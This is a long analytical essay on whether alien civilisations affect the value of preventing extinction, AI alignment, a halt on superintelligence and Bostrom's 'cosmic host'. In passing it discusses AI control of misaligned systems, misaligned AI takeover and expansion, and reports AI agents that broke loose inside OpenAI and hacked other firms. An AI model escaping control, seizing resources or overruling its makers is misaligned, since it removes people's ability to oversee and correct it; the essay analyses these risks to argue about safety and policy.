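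In some cases it might do harm. AI control is a set of methods for getting useful work out of an AI that may be misaligned while preventing it from causing a disaster. Riché worries that control might stop early, weak AIs from destroying us, and that we might then build a stronger misaligned AI that could also spread through space. In the optimistic case with a ratio of 0.75, suppose that control saves us in a tenth of all possible futures, and that all of those futures then end with a misaligned AI spreading. S rises from 0.75 to 0.85, the chance of an aligned future stays at 0.5, and U falls from 0.625 to 0.575. In general, saving a future helps only if its chance of ending well is greater than C, which is 0.5 here. Control could easily meet that condition if the extra time went into alignment research, and Riché thinks it unlikely that his argument makes work on control harmful overall.

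Ordinary alignment research also loses a little value. The table's figure of 1 holds S fixed, but if aligned AIs always spread, aligning more AIs will raise S unless misaligned ones spread less often. If a misaligned AI still has an even chance of spreading, each unit of probability that research adds to alignment gains 1 − 0.5 × C. The gain is 1 if nobody would replace us. It falls to 0.75 if the ratio is 0.75, because half the failures that the research prevents would have left the galaxies to someone else. Ordinary alignment research is still worth more than any other work in the table except the idealised improvement in alignment at a fixed S.

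The most unusual result is that a misaligned AI that fills the universe with worthless things does more harm than one that kills us and stays put, if others would have used those galaxies well. If the universe is otherwise empty, spreading does no extra harm. Riché calls preparing for a failure of alignment "Plan B", and one of its aims would be to make a misaligned AI less likely to spread. He suggests training early systems to want to avoid colonising space. If an AI later proved to be aligned and willing to let people change its goals, its makers could remove the preference.

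If an AI has taken over despite being trained to obey, its makers evidently had little control over its goals, and training it to avoid space might have failed too. But the training could also fail only partially, and an AI might learn to avoid space without learning to care about people. Since this plan has little downside if alignment succeeds, it seems worth studying even if it works only occasionally.

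### Is misaligned AI worth nothing?

The case for containment depends on how good or bad a misaligned AI's civilisation would be. If its value is m rather than 0, stopping it from spreading gains C − m. In the optimistic case, if the ratio stays at 0.75, C also rises or falls with m, and the gain is 0.5 − 0.75m. Containment is therefore worthwhile unless a misaligned AI would produce more than two thirds of the value of an aligned one.

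Some people think an AI takeover might produce a good deal of value. At the symposium, MacAskill thought it at least 80% likely that a takeover would lead to many conscious AIs, whose lives could be good or bad. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, expected a takeover to lead to a single AI that was not conscious and shared no human values.

A misaligned AI might also be much worse than nothing. MacAskill pointed out in his reply to Ord that an AI that promotes suffering is much worse than one that promotes something valueless. If m is −1, containment gains 1.25 in the optimistic case, and it would gain 1 even if no other civilisation existed. Someone who expects misaligned AI to cause great suffering therefore has a reason to keep it out of space whether or not aliens exist.

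Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, asked Riché why, if it is fine for other civilisations to take over, we shouldn't build a misaligned AI and release it. Riché replied that humanity and the aliens are like random draws from the civilisations that might become space-faring, each with some chance of aligning its AI. An AI that we already know is misaligned does not belong to that group. In the optimistic case, leaving the galaxies to others is worth 0.5, sending out a civilisation of our own is worth 0.67 on average, and releasing a misaligned AI is worth 0. So the argument that others would replace us does not justify carelessness with AI.

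### Would aliens do better at alignment?

The assumption that aliens align their AI as often as we do can matter even more. Riché's pessimistic case gives us a 1% chance of alignment, which makes what spreads from Earth aligned about 2% of the time, and he gives aliens the same 2%. That is reasonable for someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible for anybody, but not for someone who thinks humans are unusually reckless. If we succeeded 2% of the time and aliens succeeded two thirds of the time, C would be about 0.5. Each unit of probability that something spread from Earth would then lose 0.48, so it would be better for the universe if nothing did. Riché accepts that the ratio could exceed 1 for people who think humanity is especially bad at alignment or has especially worrying values.

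The assumption could also be wrong in our favour. If aliens succeeded half as often as we did, the ratio would drop to about 0.38, and preventing extinction would keep more than 60% of its value. The figure of three quarters is far less certain than it looks in the table, because Riché's 80% confidence interval for the value that others would produce per unit of resources runs from a quarter of ours to twice ours. Multiplied by 0.84, that gives ratios from 0.21 to 1.68. Preventing extinction would lose only about a fifth of its long-run value at the lower ratio and would do harm at the higher one.

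Another objection is that our civilisation differs from the others because we can influence it. John said at Tremlett's symposium that he can steer what humans do towards the futures he judges best, but cannot control what aliens do. MacAskill made a similar point about using our own prospects to estimate theirs. Suppose our civilisation is on course to achieve value V, but by all working on it we could raise this to V+ or lower it to V−. It would be arbitrary to assume that aliens will achieve V rather than V+ or V−. If we can really change our own future, we should be able to think that our prospects are considerably better or worse than those of a randomly chosen civilisation.

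Riché replied to John that his hypothesis is about the value to expect from each civilisation, not about who controls it. He told MacAskill that the choice between V, V+ and V− is unlikely to matter much as long as they differ by less than 1%. The differences might become large, he said, only for people who are much more certain of their impact, such as those choosing the values of the first superintelligence.

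His answer to John is right, but his answer to MacAskill fits badly with his own conclusions. Alignment given survival can be the main target only if we can change the value of our civilisation a good deal. If all of us together could change it by less than 1%, there would be little point in trying. If we can change it by much more, then people who expect humanity to make that effort, and who have some reason to think aliens are less likely to, have a reason to think we would do better than average. That makes our survival more valuable again.

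Even on Riché's figures, human survival keeps some of its long-run value. MacAskill thought the argument could lower the value of preventing extinction by at most a factor of ten, and Riché agreed. Riché added that the value could fall further if another intelligent species would appear on Earth soon after our extinction, or if intelligent life is much more common than he estimates, perhaps because it can arise around red dwarfs, which are small, long-lived stars.

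### People alive now

None of this affects the reasons that people alive today have to avoid extinction. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion of us, lowering its probability by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, regardless of who later settles the galaxies. Riché's discount applies only to the value of the long-run future, and he says the nearer-term reasons for reducing nuclear and biological risks remain. The 7.92 billion deaths in the smaller war in Tabarrok's version of Parfit's comparison are also no less bad.

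The weight given to these reasons depends on how one compares existing people with people who might exist. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who took part in the symposium, thinks that creating happy people does not in itself make the world better. In his view, preventing extinction mainly benefits the billions who would otherwise die. But he gives priority to making the future go well if we survive, because far more beings could live in it.

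MacAskill estimated that present-day Americans would together be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. He based this on the US government's valuation of a statistical life at around $10 million. Tremlett doubted that the figure can be used this way, because departments designed it for choosing between much smaller investments. But even a far lower figure would justify a lot of spending on pandemic defences, without any appeal to what might happen in distant galaxies.

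MacAskill also sees this as a reason for people who care about the long run to work on something other than preventing extinction. He expects society to spend more on preventing extinction as the dangers become clearer, because most people want to stay alive. He doesn't expect it to spend much on reducing the harm a misaligned AI would do after killing us, however strong the case for doing so.

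## The view that others are a reason to build superintelligence

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, argued in 2022 that humanity should eventually build superintelligence, partly because aliens who could replace us if we died out might otherwise overpower us. His other reason is that an aligned superintelligence could make the future far better than humans could alone. He also campaigns for the world to stop trying to build one now, which is compatible with his argument if the aliens are far enough away.

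### Four futures

Soares compared four futures. In the first, humans work out how to aim a superintelligence at what they would ideally want, and then build it. In the second, humans continue forever without advanced AI or any radical increase in their own intelligence. Soares finds this so implausible that he asks readers to imagine we live in a simulation whose operator keeps blocking those technologies. In the third, a random alien species that has solved its own alignment problem arrives tomorrow and takes over everything we could have reached. In the fourth, humans build a misaligned superintelligence.

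He graded the outcomes on a seven-level scale. A "Strong Utopia" achieves at least 95% of the future's potential value. A "Weak Utopia" falls short of that but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious but merely human civilisations. A "Pretty Good" future is at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022. The next two grades, both called "Meh", are at least as good as an empty universe, and they differ in whether the future contains a lot of conscious experience or little to none. A "Weak Dystopia" is worse than an empty universe, and a "Strong Dystopia" is about as bad as physics allows.

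Soares expects the first future to be much better than the second. He expects the fourth to be a wasteland with no value in it, and much worse than what a random alien species would make. (How good the aliens' future would be depends on their values.)

The argument about aliens depends on the second future, in which humanity has no superintelligence. Soares gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower us, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would do so, and a 20% chance that we would keep control of our part of the universe. He thinks humans left undisturbed would have at least an 80% chance of a future that is Pretty Good or better. Multiplying the last two chances gives about a 16% to 20% chance that humans would both keep control and reach such a future.

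He calls these "ass numbers", meaning off-the-cuff guesses that do not come from a model. He says he might revise them if he thought for a few more minutes.

The odds of 4 to 1 can be right only if aliens are very likely to come. Soares expects them because humanity seems to have appeared early in the history of the universe, perhaps within a billion years of when life first became possible. If intelligent life evolves easily, expansionist aliens will eventually hold every galaxy and leave new species nowhere to arise, so all species should appear early, as we did. He calls this weak-to-moderate evidence, which is weak support for an 80% chance of defeat. Ord could not accept that figure, because he thinks we are more likely than not to be alone in the part of the universe we can affect. If the chance that anybody will ever come is 40%, for example, the chance that they will overpower us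 cannot be higher.

That is still a large risk. Someone who halves Soares's estimate has almost as much reason to want a defence.

### Eventually, but not soon

Soares also uses the date of our arrival to estimate how far away aliens are. He thinks intelligence could have evolved on Earth about 100 million years sooner if the dinosaurs had not delayed it. If aliens were common within 100 million light years, some would probably have used that time to come here and take the planet. He therefore expects the nearest to be further away than that.

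At such distances, starting sooner gains almost no territory. If a rival starts expanding today from 100 million light years away at nearly the speed of light, and we do the same, the two fronts meet halfway after about 50 million years. If we start a century late, they meet about 50 light years closer to us, out of 50 million.

But the rival might have set out long ago, in which case we can infer little about when it will arrive from the distance to its home. If expanding civilisations visibly change the galaxies they settle, it is somewhat reassuring that we see no sign of them, because light from the start of an expansion would reach us before the expansion did. If an expansion began D light years away and moves at a fraction v of the speed of light, and we cannot yet see it, it will take at least D × (1/v − 1) more years to reach us.

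| Speed of the expansion | From 100 million light years | From 50,000 light years | From Proxima Centauri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 100 million years | 50,000 years | 4 years |
| 90% | 11 million years | 5,600 years | 6 months |
| 99% | 1 million years | 500 years | 2 weeks |
| 99.99% | 10,000 years | 5 years | 4 hours |

If Soares is right about the distance, humanity could wait a thousand years before building superintelligence and still have it before any visible expansion arrived, even one moving at 99.99% of the speed of light. That guarantee is much weaker for aliens in our galaxy, and there is none for invisible aliens. But if invisible aliens are equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 million years, the chance that they arrive in any given century is one in a million.

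### The call for a halt

The danger from AI is much closer. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) writes that if anyone builds AI smarter than humans with "anything remotely like the current techniques", everyone on Earth will most likely die. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026), he thinks this could happen within a decade, and he has not paid into his retirement account for the last ten years.

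Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, shares this view. Both men also helped write *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), in which MIRI researchers say they expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's understanding, and think only an aggressive response from governments could prevent it. A year after the book came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) pointed to AI agents that had broken loose inside OpenAI, got onto the internet and hacked other firms. MIRI has drafted a sample treaty to show that a worldwide halt on frontier AI is possible. *Announcing* (MIRI, 2026) says that, of the approaches to AI governance the institute compared, only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe.

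In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would probably mean never building superintelligence, and that this would be worse than a moderate existential risk. In wolajacy's view, AI progress depends on a wave of investment and on the slow improvement of computer chips, and a pause would scare off the investors, who would be hard to win back.

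Suppose, in wolajacy's favour, that never building superintelligence is as bad as extinction. Suppose also that building it now has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that a halt would give researchers time to reduce this to 20%. The halt is then worthwhile if its chance of becoming permanent is less than 37.5%, because 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5. For someone who thinks the present risk is 10% and that a halt would lower it to 5%, the limit is only about 5%. So people who are fairly optimistic about alignment do have a reason to worry that a halt would become permanent.

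But a loss of investment seems unlikely to last forever. Chips would keep improving, as wolajacy grants, and investors have returned to AI after earlier slumps. Soares's second future would require humanity to refuse superintelligence in every century for 100 million years, which is why he says it would realistically take something like a permanent dictatorship. This is a reason to write a treaty that people can later amend, and to keep working on alignment while the treaty is in force.

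### Defence without superintelligence

Soares thinks aliens would "inevitably" overpower a civilisation that lacked the greatest intelligence physically possible and the technology that comes with it. He notes that a human can hold fewer than ten things in working memory, while an artificial mind might attend to millions of complex thoughts at once.

His second future excludes radical improvements to human intelligence as well as superintelligence, and humanity's prospects look better if such improvements are allowed. One reader replied that people could raise their intelligence by a few points in each generation. A hundred million years is about four million generations, so even very slow improvement might produce descendants who were superior intelligences. Soares has shown that we would need some superior intelligence on our side, but it might not have to be artificial.

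Narrower technology might also achieve more than he allows. Physics presumably limits how fast a ship can fly and how much energy a weapon can deliver. A civilisation with specialised AI might reach those limits over millions of years. A cleverer attacker would then have no better hardware, though it could still have better strategy. A defence spread over millions of light years also cannot wait for orders from home, so the systems at the border would have to handle unfamiliar attacks alone. It is hard to see how they could do so without being generally intelligent. Narrow technology would therefore be a risky defence against a superintelligent attacker, though "inevitably" seems too strong.

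### Naudé's case for speed

The economist Wim Naudé (2023) draws the opposite conclusion about timing in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that any advanced civilisation we meet will probably be an AI, because others are likely to follow the path he expects us to take. He also argues that such an AI would threaten our existence.

The dark forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Cixin Liu, holds that civilisations hide because any that reveals itself risks destruction. Naudé presents it as a game between Earth and an unknown civilisation at Proxima Centauri. Earth chooses whether to broadcast a signal. If it does, the aliens can reply, stay silent or strike. A strike destroys Earth and benefits the aliens, since Earth can no longer attack them. Every other outcome is worth zero to both sides. The aliens therefore do best by striking. Earth can foresee this, so it does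 best by staying silent.

This result comes almost entirely from the game's payoffs. The attacker loses nothing by striking, the strike always works, and friendly contact has no value. Suppose instead that the aliens would gain b by removing a possible enemy, lose c by striking, and gain t from trade or conversation with us. They should then strike only if b − c is greater than t. Naudé mentions one possible source of loss, that a strike might reveal the attacker's position to others. He also warns that humans may be projecting their own motives onto machines, which might prefer to cooperate or avoid each other and might be able to make whatever they want at home.

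His second reason is competition for resources. Natural selection may favour civilisations that expand, and even a peaceful one might settle its neighbourhood to stop a hostile one from doing so. An alien superintelligence might therefore have a strong motive to colonise the Earth before humans could spread beyond it.

Naudé concludes that we should speed up AI development as a precaution, keep the economy growing, and put more effort into explaining the Fermi paradox. He says alien AI may eventually destroy us if we don't build a superintelligence, but that with one "we face at least a small probability of survival".

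An encounter far in the future would undermine the case for speed. Naudé cites an estimate that we will meet expanding aliens in about 500 million years. Getting superintelligence 50 years sooner would lengthen our preparations by one part in ten million, while increasing the risk from our own AI, whose alignment he agrees is unsolved. The aliens in his game are close enough for 50 years to matter, but a civilisation at Proxima Centauri that was millions of years ahead could probably destroy us long before we caught up, unless a new superintelligence could reach the limits of technology within a few years.

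There is also some evidence against neighbours who attack on sight. Oxygen and other chemical signs of life have been in the Earth's atmosphere for hundreds of millions of years, and nobody has sterilised the planet. Neighbours who attack only technological species are harder to rule out, because our radio signals are only about a century old. Only aliens within roughly 50 light years could have heard them and attacked by now.

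So the existence of aliens favours building superintelligence quickly only if they are hostile, close or about to arrive, not yet ready to attack, and weak enough for a new superintelligence to beat.

### Quiet neighbours

If aliens are already here and choose not to show themselves, building superintelligence might turn them against us. In *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?*, Magnus Vinding (2023) thinks most people are too sure that there are no advanced aliens on or around the Earth. The usual argument is that if aliens were common enough to have reached us, we would see what they had built across the sky. Vinding replies with an example in which each sphere 300 million light years in radius, containing some 67,500 large galaxies, has one advanced civilisation. One that arose 600 million years ago could have reached us by now, even from the next sphere. The light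 we see from further out left before most of the other civilisations arose, so we might see nothing even if a third of them were of a kind visible from afar.

In the model Vinding developed from this idea, quiet expansionists spread as widely as other expanding civilisations but leave the galaxies looking untouched. They also let life evolve in the space they hold. They might do this to study young civilisations, to stay hidden from enemies or to keep their own society from drifting apart. But they would not allow a young civilisation to become powerful enough to rival them.

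Critics doubt that such restraint could last, since a single faction that broke the rule would be visible from afar. One suggested that quiet civilisations would expand more slowly, because they couldn't capture most of a star's energy without being seen, and would lose territory to louder ones. Vinding answers that a large majority could hold rebels in check, and that the fastest way to expand may be to send light scouts without building large structures. He adds that quiet expansionists would let life develop, so a universe with them would contain more civilisations like ours, and it would be unsurprising to find ourselves in such a universe. He cautions against drawing strong conclusions from such arguments.

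If the model is right, Soares's argument for building superintelligence fails. Such aliens could have destroyed us at any time but have not, so we lose nothing by remaining weak. A new superintelligence might be the first thing on Earth that they considered a threat, and it would face opponents with a head start of perhaps hundreds of millions of years. They might stop it peacefully or destroy us along with it.

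More distant aliens might react badly too. In *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011), the physicist Adrian Kent suggests that selection on a cosmic scale may tend to extinguish species that conspicuously advertise themselves and their habitats. Naudé likewise wants humanity to keep radio silence and avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilisation, which is in tension with his wish that we hurry to build the AI that would let us expand. An aligned superintelligence could at least choose to be discreet, but a misaligned one that was grabbing resources might attract attention while we were still living beside it.

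How much this should count depends on how likely such aliens are. Vinding says a 1 in 10,000 chance that aliens are nearby would make them worth studying, though not necessarily a strong influence on decisions. At that probability, even aliens certain to destroy us for building superintelligence would add only 0.01 percentage points to the risk of building it, far less than the risk Soares sees from misalignment. If the probability were 5% or 10%, such aliens would be among the main reasons not to build it.

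### The danger to others

Other civilisations have as much reason to fear a misaligned AI from Earth as we have to fear theirs. Soares thinks a sphere about 250 million light years in radius is at stake in what we build. A misaligned AI might fill that region with worthless things before it met anyone able to stop it, which would prevent any species from evolving there later. Aliens outside that region would then have a hostile neighbour.

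The AI might not need ships, because it could broadcast computer code that takes over any civilisation that runs it, as Naudé imagines an alien AI doing. One proposed response is to broadcast a warning while humans still control the transmitters. The warning would say that Earth may soon produce a dangerous AI, and that listeners should not run or build anything on instructions from Earth until they have checked who is in charge there.

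The message is also meant to help humans. Aliens watching us might treat us better for having sent it. An AI considering a takeover would have less to gain if its targets were on their guard. The message could also say that aliens should be kinder to an AI that had treated its makers well, which would give the AI a reason to keep us alive.

Commenters objected that the signal would need enormous energy to be heard, that nobody knows where to aim it, and that any aliens watching us would already know our situation. The author suggests aiming at the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, because one beam could cover many stars there. A malicious signal sent ten years after the warning would arrive ten years after it, while ships travelling at 99% of the speed of light would arrive about 25,000 years after it. The warning could therefore be useful against ships, but it would give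 little notice of a malicious signal, which is the attack it is mainly about.

The warning's effect on the AI is also doubtful. A superintelligence could estimate how likely it was that anyone had heard it, and a faint signal to an unknown audience would probably not change its plans much. The author concedes that a warning would do far less good than not creating a misaligned superintelligence. Concern for other civilisations therefore supports the same delay as concern for ourselves, at least until people know how to align what they build.

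## The view that we should build AI that respects older civilisations

Concern for other civilisations might also affect what values we give an AI. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that minds far more powerful than ours (the "cosmic host") probably exist, that they may share rules of conduct ("cosmic norms"), and that any superintelligence we build should respect those rules. The paper is a draft in outline form, and he offers most of its claims as possibilities. One is that the host may dislike delays that reduce the chance of superintelligence ever being built, which would count against a long halt to AI development.

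### Why a host probably exists

The cosmic host is the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale of existence, including any other universes. Bostrom thinks there probably is one, because it could exist in several ways.

We may be living in a simulation, in which case whoever runs it belongs to the host. If advanced civilisations run vast numbers of simulations of histories like ours, most people with experiences like ours are inside one. The universe may also be infinite and so contain infinitely many advanced civilisations, though Bostrom says it is arguably unlikely that the observable universe contains any. Some theories in physics imply that there are many other universes. Gods would count as a host if they exist, and so would superintelligences that humans build later, so we may spend almost all of our lives in the presence of a host that we have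 yet to create.

The first possibility is more complicated if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics is right and every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Suppose a fair quantum coin decides whether a simulator arises, and the simulator would make a thousand copies of our history. If only one outcome happens, there is about a 50% chance that we are simulated. If both happen, one branch contains a thousand simulated histories and each branch contains an unsimulated original, so about 99.8% of people in our position are simulated. Bostrom points out that the expected number of simulated copies is the same either way, so whether many-worlds is right may make no practical difference to someone who cares about everyone impartially.

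The religious transhumanist Lincoln Cannon draws a stronger conclusion in *God, the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024). He calls it incoherent to trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. But someone could consistently think that humans will be the first to develop it. And Bostrom's definition of a host requires only power, so a host might not deserve anyone's trust.

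Having so many ways for a host to exist makes the first premise easy to accept, but they lead to very different hosts.

| Kind of host | Could it act on the Earth? | What might give us a reason to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Simulators | Yes, unless their own purposes prevent it | They could reward us, punish us or end our world |
| Gods | Yes, on most accounts | How they treat us, perhaps after death |
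| Civilisations we will meet | Eventually | How they treat us after contact |
| Civilisations we can never meet | No | Only what each side can predict about the other |
| Superintelligences we build | Eventually | How they treat us, though we help to choose their values |

Someone who is sure that the universe is infinite but doubts the rest should be confident only that a host exists that can never reach us. The later steps of the argument are much harder to defend for that kind of host.

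### Influence without contact

A host might lack control over our region because it is too far away, or because it chooses not to interfere. A simulation might be useless to its operators if they meddled with it. Bostrom compares the choice not to interfere with that of parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. Even if they could legally inject the child with a serum that guaranteed it, they might refrain out of respect for the child's autonomy.

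The host might still care what we do. It might want the beings here to have good lives. Or one member might want us to behave a certain way because another member is predicting our behaviour and will act on that prediction in ways that affect the first.

An older civilisation could influence us in two ways. We might come within its reach later, for example through contact with aliens. It could also make the fate of things we care about depend on what it expects us to do. For example, a civilisation in another universe might have power over billions of animals and want young civilisations to treat their own digital minds well. It could study how species like ours tend to think, and treat its animals better if it predicts that we will comply. Even without communication, we may have a reason to comply if we care about those animals and can work out the arrangement.

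For this to work, the distant civilisation has to model us accurately, and we have to guess what it wants and what it would do in return. We also have to accept that our choice matters to a prediction we cannot causally affect. A causal decision theorist would deny this, as in the case of the copy that might send a million dollars. An evidential decision theorist would agree only if the prediction tracked our choice.

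### How norms could form

Bostrom accepts that the members of the host might be in conflict or have nothing to do with each other, in which case there may be no cosmic norms. He suggests three ways norms could form.

Members might come to want the same things. Societies with AI advisers and the technology to redesign themselves might drift towards similar values, though human societies have not yet. For all we know, AIs that escape their makers' control might also tend to go wrong in similar ways. Norms that arose like this would show that the members were alike, but might have nothing to do with what is good.

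Norms could also develop through contact, as they have between countries. Even civilisations that are fighting each other might support a common rule, just as two countries at war might both wish that a stronger party would force them to stop. But a norm differs from a command because each side expects the others to follow it and can respond if they don't, so the rules of a civilisation millions of years ahead of its neighbours may just be orders. Distance also makes agreement harder. Civilisations 100 million light years apart would wait 200 million years for the answer to a question, so they could hardly negotiate, and each could check only what the other did near their shared border. Such norms might settle where a civilisation may expand, but probably not how it treats the minds it creates deep inside its territory.

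Members that never meet might cooperate by predicting each other. The evidential version of this idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), says that in a big enough universe many agents reason roughly as we do, so our decision to help others with different values is evidence that they will help us. Suppose we lose 1 by helping and gain 3 if our counterpart helps. Let r be the increase in the probability that our counterpart helps if we do. Helping is worthwhile if 3r is greater than 1, so r must exceed one third. For an exact copy r is 1, but for a creature with a different evolutionary history and its own view of decision theory, it could be close to zero. This route to norms therefore works less well among dissimilar minds, which cosmic norms are supposed to cover.

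### Reasons to comply

Bostrom says we may have both prudential and moral reasons to follow cosmic norms. The prudential reason is that the host may treat us, or the things we care about, better if we do. The host's influence may be indirect. *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom, 2022), which first described the host, gives the example of a worker whose pay depends only on a junior manager. The worker should still consider what the senior manager wants, because the junior manager does.

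He suggests three possible moral reasons. One, which he calls the constitutive reason, is that cosmic norms might be part of what morality is. According to the 2022 draft, a society's moral norms are the rules that describe how its members would praise and blame each other if they corrected obvious mistakes. Families, professions and humanity as a whole all have norms, and the norms of the largest community of all would then be a kind of higher morality.

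This account may make morality depend too much on power, because powerful groups have more say in which norms take hold. Bostrom replies that norms often protect the weak, for example because an elite faction once needed popular support. He adds that even in a society whose norm was "might makes right", might would not make right in our sense of the word, because our moral words may refer to what our own norms pick out. This is a good reply to a tyrant, but it applies equally to the host. If "wrong" means what our norms pick out, a host with different norms is using a different concept, and we would need some further reason to care about that concept.

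The derivative reason is that, under ordinary morality, we should often go along with other people's wishes. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, you shouldn't force it shut just because you are stronger. Guests should follow the house rules even when they seem odd, and immigrants should obey laws they think are mildly harmful. These examples are persuasive partly because the other people have said what they want and don't want much. The host has made no requests that we know of, and it might want an enormous amount.

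The epistemic reason applies if there are moral truths that do not depend on anyone's norms. Bostrom asks why our species, with its peculiar evolution and troubled history, should be better at finding those truths than a typical member of the host, which would know far more about almost everything else. That seems right, but we may only have access to the host's moral opinions through our own moral thinking. He suggests imagining how a dispute would look to an impartial observer, or to one that had evolved differently, and keeping resources available until we know more.

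If humanity waits until it knows more, it might be less willing to comply with cosmic norms. Selfish people behind a "veil of ignorance" may agree to fair rules because they don't know whether they will turn out to be strong or weak. Once they find out, the strong have less reason to agree. Similarly, a future humanity that knew nobody could punish it might ignore cosmic norms unless it already cared about them for moral reasons.

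The argument requires five things to be true. Members of the host must be rational enough for us to reason about, coordinate, care about what happens in places like ours, and have norms that give us reason to comply. We or our AI must also be able to find out what those norms are. If each condition has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. Bostrom thinks cosmic cooperation is worth some investment even if it has only a small chance of working. That is reasonable when complying requires little sacrifice, but these odds would not justify giving up most of what we value.

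### What a good cosmic citizen would do

Bostrom compares building a superintelligence to raising a child. Parents usually want their children to be good members of the community as well as loyal to the family. A superintelligence that is a good cosmic citizen would cooperate broadly, respect the host's preferences and contribute to the common good. It might help make peace between other members in conflict, though he warns that clumsy outsiders can make a war worse.

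An AI that respected older civilisations could keep some resources for its own purposes and might have some influence over the norms, but the cosmic order would determine how much. Votes might be allocated by person, civilisation, seniority or energy. If the host were a single civilisation that used all the starlight of its galaxy, humanity would have half the votes under a system of one vote per civilisation, but almost none under a system based on energy. Bostrom thinks we should not insist on whichever system seems fairest to us. *Acausal normalcy*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, allows for a more assertive role. It describes a society of civilisations that never meet but each have some influence on what the whole society values. A civilisation could promote a norm by refusing certain kinds of trade, much as countries impose embargoes.

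According to the 2022 draft's guesses about cosmic norms, we should avoid harming local examples of things the host probably cares about, support cooperation that benefits everyone, and secure resources that we can later place under the control of those norms. We should also be modest and willing to listen. Bostrom thinks the norms may have a short version that anyone could understand, such as "loving kindness". He would also like the AI to look after the humans who made it, and says that a small share of resources might do a lot for them. If humanity kept a single galaxy, that would be one in 20 billion of those we could reach.

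Building AI that respects older civilisations is a different aim from alignment. If cosmic norms called for leaving most galaxies to others, an aligned AI would comply only if its makers would agree after enough thought, whereas a good cosmic citizen might comply anyway. The two would behave alike if people would, on reflection, want to respect the norms. In that case, alignment would be the safer way to get a good cosmic citizen, because it would not require giving an AI an independent reason to overrule humans.

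### Would the host want superintelligence soon?

Cosmic norms probably have little effect here now, because people don't know what the norms are, mostly don't care, and have no power beyond Earth. A superintelligence could work out the norms and act on them throughout our region. Bostrom therefore thinks a host that cares about this region may want us to build a superintelligence, as long as it would be cooperative. An AI fully aligned with the host would pose little risk to the host, because it would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist. A less obedient AI might still be a useful trading partner, but a quarrelsome one could be worse for the host than no AI at all.

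Delay in itself seems fairly unimportant to the host, since a century is short on a cosmic scale. It would matter more to a host that cared about the people alive now, about 60 million of whom die each year. There may also be many digital minds whose lives count. Bostrom guesses that their number and sophistication might be doubling each year, so a one-year pause in making AI more capable could more than double the amount of digital life before superintelligence arrives. That could be good or bad, depending on what those lives are like.

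Delay could also make superintelligence more or less likely to be cooperative, and Bostrom does not know which. Researchers might solve alignment if they had more time, but computing power would also build up, which might make the eventual jump in AI abilities more sudden and harder to manage.

Bostrom is more confident that most delays make it less likely that anyone ever builds superintelligence. New weapons could cause extinction first, or a regime might use AI censorship and lie detectors to suppress dissent permanently. He compares two six-month pauses. In the first, a developer about a year ahead of its closest competitor works out how to build superintelligence, then voluntarily waits six months to check its safety mechanisms. In the second, campaigners persuade world leaders to ban everyone from running advanced AI models for six months, shortly before superintelligence becomes possible.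 The first pause will probably end by itself, because competitors will catch up. The second could outlast its deadline if public opinion hardens and the agencies that enforce the ban gain power. He concludes that the host would probably prefer the first.

This comparison of two equally long pauses does not show that the host would reject a global moratorium. Suppose that without a moratorium, superintelligence has a 95% chance of ever arriving and, if it does, a 60% chance of being a good citizen. Suppose the moratorium lowers the chance of arrival to 90%. If a good citizen is worth 1 to the host and every other outcome is worth 0, the moratorium is worthwhile if it raises the chance of good citizenship above 63.3%, since 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.9 × 0.633. If a hostile superintelligence is as bad for the host as a good citizen is good, the threshold falls to 60.6%. Even a small improvement in safety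 would therefore make up for a fairly large risk that the ban became permanent. The first pause is also possible only if one developer has a comfortable lead and is willing to use it.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reaches a similar view of pauses without appealing to the host. He leaves out aliens, simulations and unusual decision theories, which he calls "arcane" but thinks important, and counts only the interests of people alive now. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch immediately or never, launching increases their life expectancy as long as the risk of death from AI is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

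If waiting makes AI safer, the best delay in Bostrom's model is usually less than ten years, though it is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. In many cases, the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, which resembles the leading developer's six months. Replying to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, Bostrom said he would not argue that this framing is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. The model's case for hurrying comes mostly from leaving out future generations. In the 2024 paper, by contrast, deaths during a delay count for little unless the host cares about them.

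### Goals that limited resources can satisfy

The host may care more about how much a new AI wants than about what it wants. Bostrom calls a goal resource-satiable if a limited amount of resources can mostly satisfy it. Human goals seem to be like this, since most people would much rather be sure of getting one galaxy than have a 1% chance of getting a hundred. An AI that wanted to make as many copies of some object as possible would value the two options equally, and would take the gamble if the chance rose to 2%.

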